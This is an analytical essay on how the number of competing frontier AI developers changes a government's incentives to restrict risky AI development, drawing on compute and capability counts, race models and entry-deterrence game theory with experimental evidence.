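# How the number of competing AI projects affects government willingness to restrict risky development

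## What is being counted, and what counts as restriction

Governments can restrict the development of advanced AI in many ways, from requiring developers to report accidents to closing a laboratory. Their willingness to do so may depend on how many organisations and states are building such systems. More developers now compete near the front of the field. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, finds that OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first on its index of language-model capability for about a year after March 2023, and that the longest lead since has lasted a little over three months.

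Suppose a government requires a permit to train very large AI systems, and officials learn that one company is training one without a permit. Stopping it takes one court order and one visit to a data centre. A year later, officials learn of twenty such projects, twelve at home and eight abroad. The danger is probably greater, but so is the work of stopping them, and closing one project leaves nineteen running. It is not obvious in which year the government is more likely to act.

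More projects may make a government more willing to restrict them, because each extra project adds to the danger and because punishing one developer may lead many others to expect the same and hold back (reputational deterrence). But more projects may also make a government less willing, because rivals who do not restrain themselves gain from its restraint (competitive pressure) and because its agencies can investigate and stop only so many projects in a given period (enforcement capacity).

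No published study appears to measure how willingness to restrict AI projects changes with their number, so most arguments rest on formal models or on analogies with older conflicts. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) comes fairly close. It compares having one Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) with having several. It argues that a merger would probably reduce racing among Western companies, but that the effect on racing with China is unclear, because a bigger American lead would leave more time to pause while China might respond by speeding up. The paper is a self-described rough research note, and it examines how the number of projects affects racing, security and the concentration of power, but not whether a government will restrict any of them.

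### Which projects

A project is an organisation or state programme trying to build AI at or near the most capable level, often called the frontier. An unlicensed project lacks legally required permission or operates outside any government's effective control.

Of the twenty projects in the example, twelve are at home, where the government can inspect, fine or close them if it can find them. It has only indirect means of restricting the eight abroad, such as export controls, negotiation, threats or sabotage. Additional projects at home put more strain on inspectors, while additional projects abroad give the government more to lose by holding back its own developers. It is therefore hard to predict the effect of a rise in the number of projects without knowing where it occurred.

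A government's power to restrict AI projects does not follow its borders exactly. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to frontier models that developers build, deploy or operate wholly or partly in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that the location of a company's headquarters does not by itself determine whether the Act applies. A government also cannot restrict a hidden data centre inside its own country until someone finds it.

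Projects also differ in whether they have begun. Active projects create the present danger and most of the work for inspectors. Projects that might start later matter most for deterrence, since a warning can still keep them from starting, but nobody can list them with confidence. For example, Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, claimed to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), according to Fortune (2026). Few people would have included it in a list of future frontier developers.

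Known developers can also catch up quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of the American developer Anthropic, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. General benchmarks do not test dangerous cyber skill, so this does not refute Amodei's estimate, but a count of near-frontier projects abroad may be out of date within a few months.

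### From reporting duties to shutdown

Restriction covers any government act that stops, delays or limits a project. Reporting duties are among the mildest and barely qualify. Under the RAISE Act, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, register with the state and submit risk assessments every quarter (Infobae, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. None of these rules requires a developer to get permission to train a model. But they give officials a list of projects and some warning of trouble, and officials could hardly use stronger measures without that information.

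Independent safety audits are a stricter requirement, and Illinois will impose them from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A licence condition is stricter still, because a developer that fails to meet it may not proceed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, is also considering compulsory emergency switches that could isolate or turn off an advanced model that is out of control.

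A government can also leave development alone and limit access to the finished system. On 12 June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for every user. The Associated Press called the controls Washington's most significant step to date to restrict access to the most advanced models (in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

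The strongest measures target development directly. A shutdown ends a particular project. A moratorium halts a defined kind of AI development for everyone under the government's authority. In preventive sabotage, one state damages another's project before it produces a decisive or dangerous system.

Willingness to restrict means how readily a government adopts any of these measures when it could choose not to. It is easy to confuse with the power to restrict and with success in restricting. New York may take action against companies that fail to register, but a spokesperson declined to tell reporters how. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026, which adds to the state's power. The state's willingness to use that power will become clear only when a company breaks the rules.

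American controls on chip exports show that a government can be willing and able to impose a restriction that does not fully succeed. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022, and Meituan now claims to have trained its model entirely on Chinese-made processors. If the claim is true, the controls did not prevent that project, though they may have delayed it or raised its cost. A restriction's failure is not evidence that the government was reluctant to impose it. Inaction does not prove reluctance either, because a government that leaves twenty projects alone may lack the means to stop them.

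Another objection to the June order depends on the number of projects. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports Anthropic's reply that the capability behind the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the choice it describes for officials is real. When several projects can do the same thing, restricting one of them removes little danger, and restricting them all is very disruptive.

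### Three possible curves

Let W(n) be a government's willingness to restrict when there are n projects. W is monotonic if it never decreases as n grows or never increases as n grows. The invented figures below give the chance that a government restricts any given project under three different relations between n and W.

| Relation | 1 project | 5 projects | 20 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 20% | 50% | 80% |
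| Falling | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Rising, then falling | 20% | 70% | 30% |

Two observations are not enough to identify the third curve. Someone who compared one project with twenty would see a small increase, from 20% to 30%, and might conclude that willingness rises with the number of projects, but comparing five with twenty would show a steep decline. Telling the curves apart requires at least three well-spaced counts, to check whether willingness moves in the same direction from few to several projects as from several to many. Even then, it could change direction undetected between the observed counts.

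The choice of measure can also make a government seem to have become more willing to restrict projects when it has not. Suppose a government decides each case separately and has a 10% chance of restricting any given project, however many there are. With one project, the chance that it restricts at least one is 10%. With twenty, it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A newspaper reader would think the government was growing stricter, although its willingness to restrict each project had not changed. The severity of restrictions matters for the same reason, since a government that replaces one shutdown with twenty reporting duties restricts more projects but restricts each one far less.

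The historical record is also hard to interpret because AI systems became more capable while the number of developers grew. A government that restricts AI development in 2026 after declining to do so in 2023 may be reacting to more capable models rather than to more developers. The cleanest comparison would vary only the number of projects and hold the danger of each constant, which is possible in laboratory experiments but not with the record of AI policy.

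### How many frontier projects there are

The current number of competing AI projects depends on the criterion used to count them. Common criteria are the computing power used to train a model, the model's score on capability tests, and a legal definition.

Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP in a list running to mid-2025. Twelve organisations developed them: seven American, three Chinese, one French (Mistral) and one Saudi (Aramco). Only two models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have numerical estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. These figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI could not confidently rule out that another 22 models exceed 10^25 FLOP. It also inferred some models' compute from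 test results, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against known cases.

Capability scores allow a more recent count. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150 on the Epoch AI index. By June 2026, at least seven developers had a model that scored 150 or higher: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, and Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Raising the threshold to 155 leaves three developers, all American, and raising it to 160 leaves only OpenAI and Anthropic. DemandSphere, a software vendor, lists AI laboratories without a comparable threshold, so its count is weaker evidence.

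| Criterion | Source | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | Epoch AI | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| A model above 10^26 FLOP, mid-2025 | Epoch AI | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability score of 150 or more, June 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability score of 155 or more, June 2026 | Epoch AI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Laboratories on a vendor's list | DemandSphere | 8 | 7 | France and Canada |

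The compute and capability figures are minimums, because developers disclose little and the estimates have wide margins of error. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, falls 0.27 points short of the 150-point cutoff. Google's best model in June scored 155.1 and Alibaba's scored 153.2, but their margins of error overlap so much that a cutoff between them would be nearly arbitrary.

The choice of criterion affects how many of the competing projects an American official can restrict. A high capability line leaves two or three projects, all under US jurisdiction, while the vendor's list includes almost as many Chinese projects as American ones. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Whether China has any frontier projects thus depends on whether a seven-month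 lag still counts as "near". The top is unchanged in newer scores. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports 65 points for Anthropic, 62 for OpenAI and 60 for Google on a separate index in November 2026.

Measuring a project by compute can also give a different result from measuring it by capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, nearly seven times the 9.7 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, yet the two models score almost the same. The difference in compute matters legally because, as Epoch AI notes, the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". On these estimates, GPT-5 is above the threshold and V4 Pro is just below it.

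American state laws set the threshold for AI models at 10^26 training operations. California's law applies to anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, according to the National Law Review, so a project can be covered before it has a product. New York uses the same figure and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties would not apply to a well-funded newcomer with a dangerous model and no customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register in New York by 1 January 2027. The register may eventually provide an official count, though only of developers with a connection to New York.

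Many published totals count models rather than projects. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's latest AI Index, reports 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. A single developer can account for several models, as OpenAI does for eight of the 33 on Epoch AI's compute list. Country totals can also overlap. In *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023), a model with authors at institutions in several countries counts once for each country.

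Forecasts of model counts also need converting into developer counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 24 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026 and 81 at the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148 for the later date. At the ratio in Epoch AI's compute list, 2.75 models per developer, 81 models would mean about 29 developers, and probably fewer, since established companies keep adding models of their own. Twenty frontier projects is a plausible number for the late 2020s, but it is higher than any of the developer counts in the table. Government action on AI so far can show how governments behave when there are few projects or a moderate number, but it provides very little evidence about the right-hand end of any of the three curves, where there are many.

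## How more projects change the danger a government faces

A simple estimate of the combined danger from several AI projects treats their outcomes as independent. Suppose each project has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and one disaster is enough to harm everyone. The chance that all N projects avoid disaster is 0.95^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95^N. If the risk per project is p, the total is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

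| Projects | Chance of disaster | Removed by stopping one project | Removed per project by stopping all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.75% | 4.75 points | 4.88 points |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.15 points | 4.01 points |
| 30 | 78.5% | 1.13 points | 2.62 points |

Stopping one project prevents a disaster only if none of the others would have caused one anyway. If each of N projects independently has a probability p of causing a disaster, stopping one reduces the overall probability by p(1 − p)^(N − 1), which shrinks as N grows. A government therefore has less reason to restrict any single project when there are more of them, although it has more reason to restrict them all. A government that would have closed one of two dangerous laboratories might reasonably leave one of thirty alone but favour a moratorium on all thirty.

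Whether a moratorium is worthwhile also depends on its drawbacks. Halting all projects removes eight times as much risk when there are thirty as when there are two, but it also stops fifteen times as many projects. If each would have produced something useful, the losses may grow faster than the benefit. If most of the drawbacks stay the same regardless of the number of projects, such as the political effort of passing a law, a moratorium becomes more worthwhile as projects multiply.

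Stopping only some of the projects reduces the risk less than proportionally. If there are thirty projects, stopping the first ten lowers the risk by 14.4 points, the next ten by 24.0 and the last ten by 40.1. A government with only enough inspectors to stop ten projects would therefore get less than a fifth of the risk reduction it would get from stopping all thirty.

### Flaws that projects share

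AI projects are not fully independent, because developers use similar training methods, hire one another's staff and read the same research. A flaw in one system may therefore be present in many. Nobody seems to have measured how closely the projects' risks are linked, but an invented example can show why the link matters.

Suppose each project still has a 5% risk, but half of it comes from a flaw common to all of them. There is a 2.5% chance that this flaw causes a disaster everywhere, and otherwise each project has a separate risk of about 2.6%. The total risk is then 7.4% for two projects, 24.8% for ten and 55.3% for thirty, well below the figures for independent risks. Stopping one of two projects removes 2.4 points instead of the 4.75 it would remove if the risks were independent. If the entire risk comes from the common flaw, the total stays at 5% however many projects there are, and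 stopping one does not reduce it while another continues.

Shared flaws therefore weaken the claim that danger grows with the number of projects. They also support a different kind of restriction, since a rule requiring every developer to fix the flaw works equally well for two projects or thirty. But a shared flaw could be worse than separate flaws with the same total probability if several simultaneous disasters would be much harder to contain than one.

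### The least cautious developer

Adding developers can raise the danger even if all of them mean well. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who can each take some step alone and want to take it only if it would benefit everyone. Each agent estimates the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. When the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value badly enough to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

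The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is one agent's chance of misjudging a harmful step as a good one. If the step's true value is −1 and errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50% with four agents and about 82% with ten. In a hypothetical case from the paper, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and lowers the temperature for everyone.

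The unilateralist's curse applies to training or releasing a dangerous AI model if any developer can decide to do so alone. Commercial developers also profit from going ahead, which probably biases their estimates of its value upwards. However, the calculation assumes that developers' errors are independent, and those who rely on similar safety tests may all be right or wrong together. The curse applies only to harmful steps. If training a model is beneficial, having more willing developers makes a needless delay less likely.

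One remedy is for each agent to demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where the value of the step is uncertain, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that an agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. Another remedy is to leave the decision to a common institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

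A licensing law replaces many developers' private judgements with one official judgement, so a government gains more from it as the number of developers grows. But national laws leave the unilateralist's curse in place between countries. If twenty states each decide whether to permit a dangerous experiment, it is most likely to happen in the state with the most favourable view of it.

### A race to build the first powerful AI

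The calculations so far hold each project's risk constant. Competition may raise that risk, because a developer that takes fewer precautions can move faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams do not affect the outcome, even if they were careless.

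A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a larger μ makes ability matter more compared with risk-taking. Abandoning all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is a large advantage when μ is 1 and a modest one when μ is 5.

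Armstrong and his co-authors then find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team would gain by changing its choice alone. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any capabilities, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, s. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the added risk balance when se/μ = 1/n, so teams choose s = μ/(en), or complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. With more teams, each is less likely to win and suffer from its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful.

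If each team knows only its own capability, the most capable team always wins, and a team cuts safety only if its capability is below en − e + 1. Adding teams raises that threshold, so more teams take risks, but it also makes weak teams, which have a reason to take risks, less likely to win.

If every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Adding teams tends to shrink this lead, which makes the leader less careful.

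The table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | μ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| All capabilities | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nothing | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 17% |
| All capabilities | 5 | 9.7% | 22% | 38% |

Extra teams do not always raise the danger. When teams know nothing about any team's capability, the risk stays at zero as long as n is no more than μ/e, which is ten teams in the fourth row. When teams know only their own capability and ability matters much more than risk-taking, Armstrong and colleagues report that a race with five teams is safer than a race with two. But with μ at 5, the risk is lowest at four teams, reaches 10% at nine and keeps rising after that. A government that sees the danger fall as the first few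 rivals appear therefore cannot assume that it will keep falling.

In a race, stopping one project also makes the remaining teams more careful, which gives a government a reason to act that it lacks when risks are independent. In the first row, removing one of five teams lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. Removing one of ten lowers it only from 80% to 78%, so a single shutdown still helps less when there are more teams. Merging two teams also leaves one fewer, and the paper recommends encouraging mergers as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

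In most of these cases, risk is higher when teams know their rivals' capabilities. At μ = 5 with ten teams, the risk rises from zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, to 38% when every team knows all of them. Laws that make developers publish what their systems can do could therefore intensify a race, though rivals would learn nothing from confidential reports to a regulator.

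In this very simple model, each team chooses its precautions once, whereas real developers release many systems over several years and can change course. No government takes part, and real projects can cause serious harm without coming first. Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rivalry leads to risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and that participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A crowded race has more participants who are behind, so it might produce more unsafe choices, but the experiment is not direct evidence about the number of competitors.

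### When unsafe teams win by moving faster

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. The teams share a market benefit in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Teams that skip safety precautions avoid the expense and advance v times as fast as those that take them, but they risk a disaster in which they would lose all their gains. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns the most, so safe behavior can spread or disappear over time.

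In a short race, where the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way, the teams as a group do better with safety if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/v. Here v is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. This threshold does not depend on the number of teams, N. The threshold for safety to spread by imitation rises with the number of teams and equals 1 − 1/(N·H_N·v), where H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The table gives both thresholds for v = 1.5.

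| Teams | Safety is better for the group above | Safety spreads by itself above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Between the two thresholds, unsafe development takes over even though the teams would be better off if all of them were safe. This is the range in which regulation would help, and it widens as more teams join. At a disaster risk of 85%, two teams would settle on safety without regulation, but five would not. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race. Bostrom's twenty countries face a similar problem, although the least cautious country acts from a mistaken belief rather than for gain, as the unsafe team does.

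In a long race the result is nearly the opposite, and more teams weaken the case for safety rules, judged by the benefit to the teams as a group. The per-round benefits matter most, and they come from a market of fixed size. Each added team takes a share of that market but pays the full cost of its own precautions, so safety becomes less worthwhile for the group. If the market is worth six times the cost of one team's precautions and nobody detects unsafe work, two teams do better with safety when the chance of disaster is above 33%, while five teams do better with it only when the chance is above 83%.

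That conclusion depends on whose welfare counts. The model includes only the teams' gains and losses, and even in its version with shared disasters, only the teams bear the damage. A government that also counted harm to the public would require safety even when the chance of disaster was much lower.

The danger also depends on which projects compete with each other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the race on networks in which each team competes only with its neighbours, in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. When every team had four neighbours, the results barely changed. When a few teams had very many connections and most had few, unsafe development became much less common. They suggest that regulators could influence every team by intervening with a well-connected minority. If so, stopping or restraining one of thirty projects could reduce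 the danger by more than the 1.13 points in the independent-risk example, provided the government chose a well-connected one.

### Racing when the total hazard is fixed

More projects can add danger by creating more chances for a disaster or by making each project move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these effects. In the paper, each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Faster work improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any laboratory, such as losing control of an AI system, destroys the value of every laboratory.

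The main version of the model assigns each of N laboratories 1/N of the industry's hazard. If all of them worked at the same constant speed, adding another would leave the total hazard unchanged, so any increase in danger must come from racing.

Laboratories do race harder as their number grows. Each one takes into account only its own share of the hazard, which gets smaller, and it has more rivals from which to win the prize. Gan measures the result as the reduction in cumulative hazard that a laboratory would require before accepting another month of delay:

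Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

Here, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the advantage from arriving a month earlier, Π is the prize, and B is what each laboratory is worth if it survives without winning. With the paper's chosen values, the required reduction is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two laboratories to 75% with three and 81% with four.

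A fifth laboratory leaves the chance of catastrophe at 81%, because the other four already spend as much on capability research as the model allows. A third laboratory, by contrast, adds 22 percentage points. In this version, a government therefore has a strong reason to stop one laboratory out of three but no reason to stop one out of five. A common rule is valuable however many laboratories there are. With three, the best shared speed reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, much more than one laboratory achieves by slowing down alone.

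Gan also considers a version in which every laboratory adds its own fixed hazard, as in the independent-risk example. Each laboratory may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case calculated, from one laboratory to five. This numerical result depends on particular assumptions and does not prove that the risk always rises.

The percentages deserve little confidence. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes it as an illustrative input. The model also gives every new laboratory a full set of computing power. If newcomers had to share a fixed supply, each laboratory would have less. However, Gan reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers still leads them to put more of those resources into speed.

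If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would face the same risk from the capabilities they shared. Gan finds that they would then slow to the speed a common rule would set, however many laboratories there were. Projects with shared methods could thus have less reason to race, as well as more flaws in common. Real developers publish late and keep much of their work private, so they would get only part of the benefit of sharing.

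Firms can also compete without racing constantly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster when AI capabilities run ahead of safety. The leader may race to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Because the model has only two firms, it doesn't show whether the leader would still pause if a third entered.

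### How many projects will enter

All these calculations take the number of competitors as given. In *The race for an artificial general intelligence*, Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri (2020) instead treat the race as a contest that teams choose whether to enter. In their model, only the most competitive teams enter, so their number stays small. If they are right, the thirty-project case may never occur at the front of the field, and a government could concentrate on a few developers.

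Many projects can be dangerous even when few are contending for first place. A developer that can cheaply match last year's leading model, as DeepSeek nearly did with GPT-5, may have no prospect of winning the race and still build something capable of serious harm. Such a project hardly matters in Armstrong's model, where only the winner can cause a disaster, but if a government is adding up independent risks, it counts as much as any other project with the same chance of disaster.

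## Punishing one project to deter the rest

A government can influence how many AI projects enter by building a reputation for closing them. Closing one of thirty independent projects, each with a 5% risk of disaster, lowers the total risk by only 1.13 percentage points, but by 16.3 points if the closure also persuades ten others to give up. This deterrent effect gives a government a reason to act against a single project, and the reason gets stronger as more potential developers are watching.

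### The entry-deterrence game

Economists developed the theory to explain why a large firm might start a price war that loses it money. A defender, such as a chain store with branches in many towns, faces a series of entrants, who decide one at a time whether to open a rival shop. If one does, the defender either yields and shares the market, or fights by cutting prices, which hurts both firms. Later entrants see how the defender treated earlier ones. In the AI version, the defender is a government, the entrants are developers considering an unlicensed project, and fighting means closing a project despite the lawsuits and political trouble that follow.

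In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011), the ordinary defender receives these payoffs for each entrant it meets.

| Outcome | Defender's points |
|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 300 |
| Entrant enters, defender yields | 160 |
| Entrant enters, defender fights | 70 |

The defender earns 70 points by fighting an entrant and 160 by yielding, so each fight loses 90 points. If an entrant stays out, the defender earns 300 points, 140 more than by yielding, so deterring one entrant more than makes up for one fight. A defender who fights the first of eight entrants and deters the other seven earns 70 + 7 × 300 = 2,170 points, while one who yields to all eight earns 1,280. With four entrants, the totals are 970 and 640.

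A fight can be worthwhile even if it deters only some later entrants. Suppose it raises the chance that each later entrant stays out by q, and the defender yields to any who enter anyway. With m later entrants, the fight is worthwhile if 140 × m × q is more than 90. This requires q to be above 64% with one later entrant, 21% with three, 9% with seven, and 3% with nineteen. A government that doubts whether punishing one project will deter others could therefore still find it worthwhile if enough projects might follow.

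*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) uses a game of this kind to show that the argument can fail. If everyone knows the payoffs and the number of entrants, the defender yields to the last entrant, because there is nobody left to deter and yielding earns it 160 points rather than 70. The last entrant knows this and enters, whatever happened before. Fighting the second-to-last entrant therefore cannot keep the last one out, so the defender yields there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier entrant, back to the first. The defender therefore yields to all eight entrants, and would still do so if there were 800.

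If governments behaved this way, the number of projects would not affect their willingness to restrict one project to deter the others. But Selten called the result a paradox because he did not expect well-informed people to play this way. He thought explaining their actual behaviour would require a theory of limited rationality.

### How doubt restores deterrence

Two papers published together in 1982 showed that fully rational players can also avoid the paradox if entrants are slightly unsure about the defender. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) assumes a small chance that the defender is committed, meaning that it would rather fight than yield even in a single encounter. An uncommitted defender can imitate a committed one by fighting. If it yields once, everyone knows that it is uncommitted, and every later entrant comes in.

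Let p be the probability that entrants give to the defender being committed, and let b be an entrant's gain if it enters unopposed. An entrant that meets a fight ends up with b − 1, which is a loss because b is between 0 and 1. When someone enters with n entrants left, including the current one, an uncommitted defender is certain to fight if p is greater than b^(n − 1). Otherwise it fights with probability

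p(1 − b^(n − 1)) / ((1 − p)b^(n − 1))

The table applies this formula with b at one half, to a defender that nobody has challenged before.

| Entrants left | Chance of fighting if p = 10% | Chance of fighting if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 78% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

Near the end of the game, an uncommitted defender has to fight sometimes but not always. If uncommitted defenders always fought, the next entrant would learn nothing about commitment from a fight and would still enter. If they never fought, a single fight would prove that the defender was committed, so bluffing would become very profitable.

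In this model, a government's willingness to restrict never falls as the number of challengers grows. It can stay near zero over a wide range of numbers and then rise quickly, at a point that depends on what challengers believe about the government. A government with a slight reputation for toughness will fight only once it faces about ten potential challengers, while one with a stronger reputation needs only four or five.

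The entrants work this out too, so a defender who still faces many entrants rarely has to fight. With p at 10% and twenty entrants, the first seventeen stay out. A government could therefore be very willing to close unlicensed projects without ever having closed one.

The companion paper, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), reaches a similar result by assuming a different kind of doubt. In its model, entrants suspect that the defender may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting, and defenders differ in how much a fight costs them. The paper proves that any defender willing to fight when n markets are under threat would also fight when more are, which is the clearest statement of the prediction that willingness to fight rises with the number of threatened markets.

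There is a limit to how much the extra entrants can achieve. Measure the cost of a fight as a multiple of what one deterred entrant is worth. In the formula of Milgrom and Roberts, no number of future entrants makes a fight worthwhile if its cost is above

d(1 − q) / (1 − d(1 − q))

The term d is the present value of one point received a period later, and q is now the chance that an entrant comes in even when it is certain to be fought. If d is 0.9 and every entrant can be deterred, the limit is 9. If half of the entrants would come in regardless, the limit drops to 0.82. A government that faces many determined projects may therefore be unwilling to punish one to deter the others, even though it expects more challenges than a government whose challengers are easily deterred.

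The theory also suggests that a defender can deter many challengers with only a few fights. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which staying out is worth at least three quarters as much to each entrant as unopposed entry, and a fought entry is worth nothing. If entrants initially think there is about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the defender always fights, a defender that does always fight will face at most four challenges, whether there are twenty entrants or two thousand. If they put the chance at one in a million, the maximum is nine. On this account, a small agency could control many projects by punishing the first few violators, assuming it can find them and is not already overloaded.

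These results depend heavily on what entrants suspect. If they also think the defender might always yield, one of them is likely to test the defender early. Kreps and Wilson suspected but had not proved that a theorist could obtain almost any outcome by carefully choosing the entrants' initial doubts, and they noted that game theory offers no help in choosing them. In the models, more challengers can make punishment rational. Experiments can test whether people respond to the number of challengers in this way.

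### Four entrants against eight

Tingley and Walter recruited participants through a Princeton University laboratory and made some of them defenders and the others entrants. The instructions used the neutral terms "first mover" and "second mover". Each defender had a one-in-three chance of being committed, which meant earning more by fighting than by yielding. Only the defenders knew whether they were committed, but entrants knew the odds and could see how the defender had responded to every earlier challenge.

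In some sessions each defender met four entrants, and in others eight. Everyone knew which number applied, and nobody took part in both kinds of session. Participants played the whole sequence four times and earned $18 to $30 for a little under an hour. Defenders chose their response before learning whether the entrant had come in, so the researchers could record the decision even when the entrant stayed out.

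The theory predicts that with eight entrants, uncommitted defenders should fight any of the first three that enter, so those three should stay out. With four, defenders should fight only some of the time from the start, and about 36% of entrants should come in. The 36% follows from the payoffs. A defender loses 90 points by fighting and gains 140 when an entrant is deterred, so an uncommitted defender is indifferent between fighting and yielding when the next entrant stays out 90/140, or 64%, of the time.

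| Behaviour at the first entrant | Four entrants | Eight entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted fighting by uncommitted defenders | Sometimes | Always |
| Observed fighting | Less than half the time | 24 percentage points lower than with four |
| Predicted entry | About 36% | None |
| Observed entry | More than 80% | About as high as with four |

Contrary to the theory, defenders facing four entrants fought at least as often early on as those facing eight, and significantly more often against the first entrant. Fighting then rose in both groups and stayed common until the second-to-last entrant, long after it had stopped being worthwhile. In the second and third periods, entrants were slightly more likely to come in when there were four of them than when there were eight. The theory predicts a much larger gap in the same direction.

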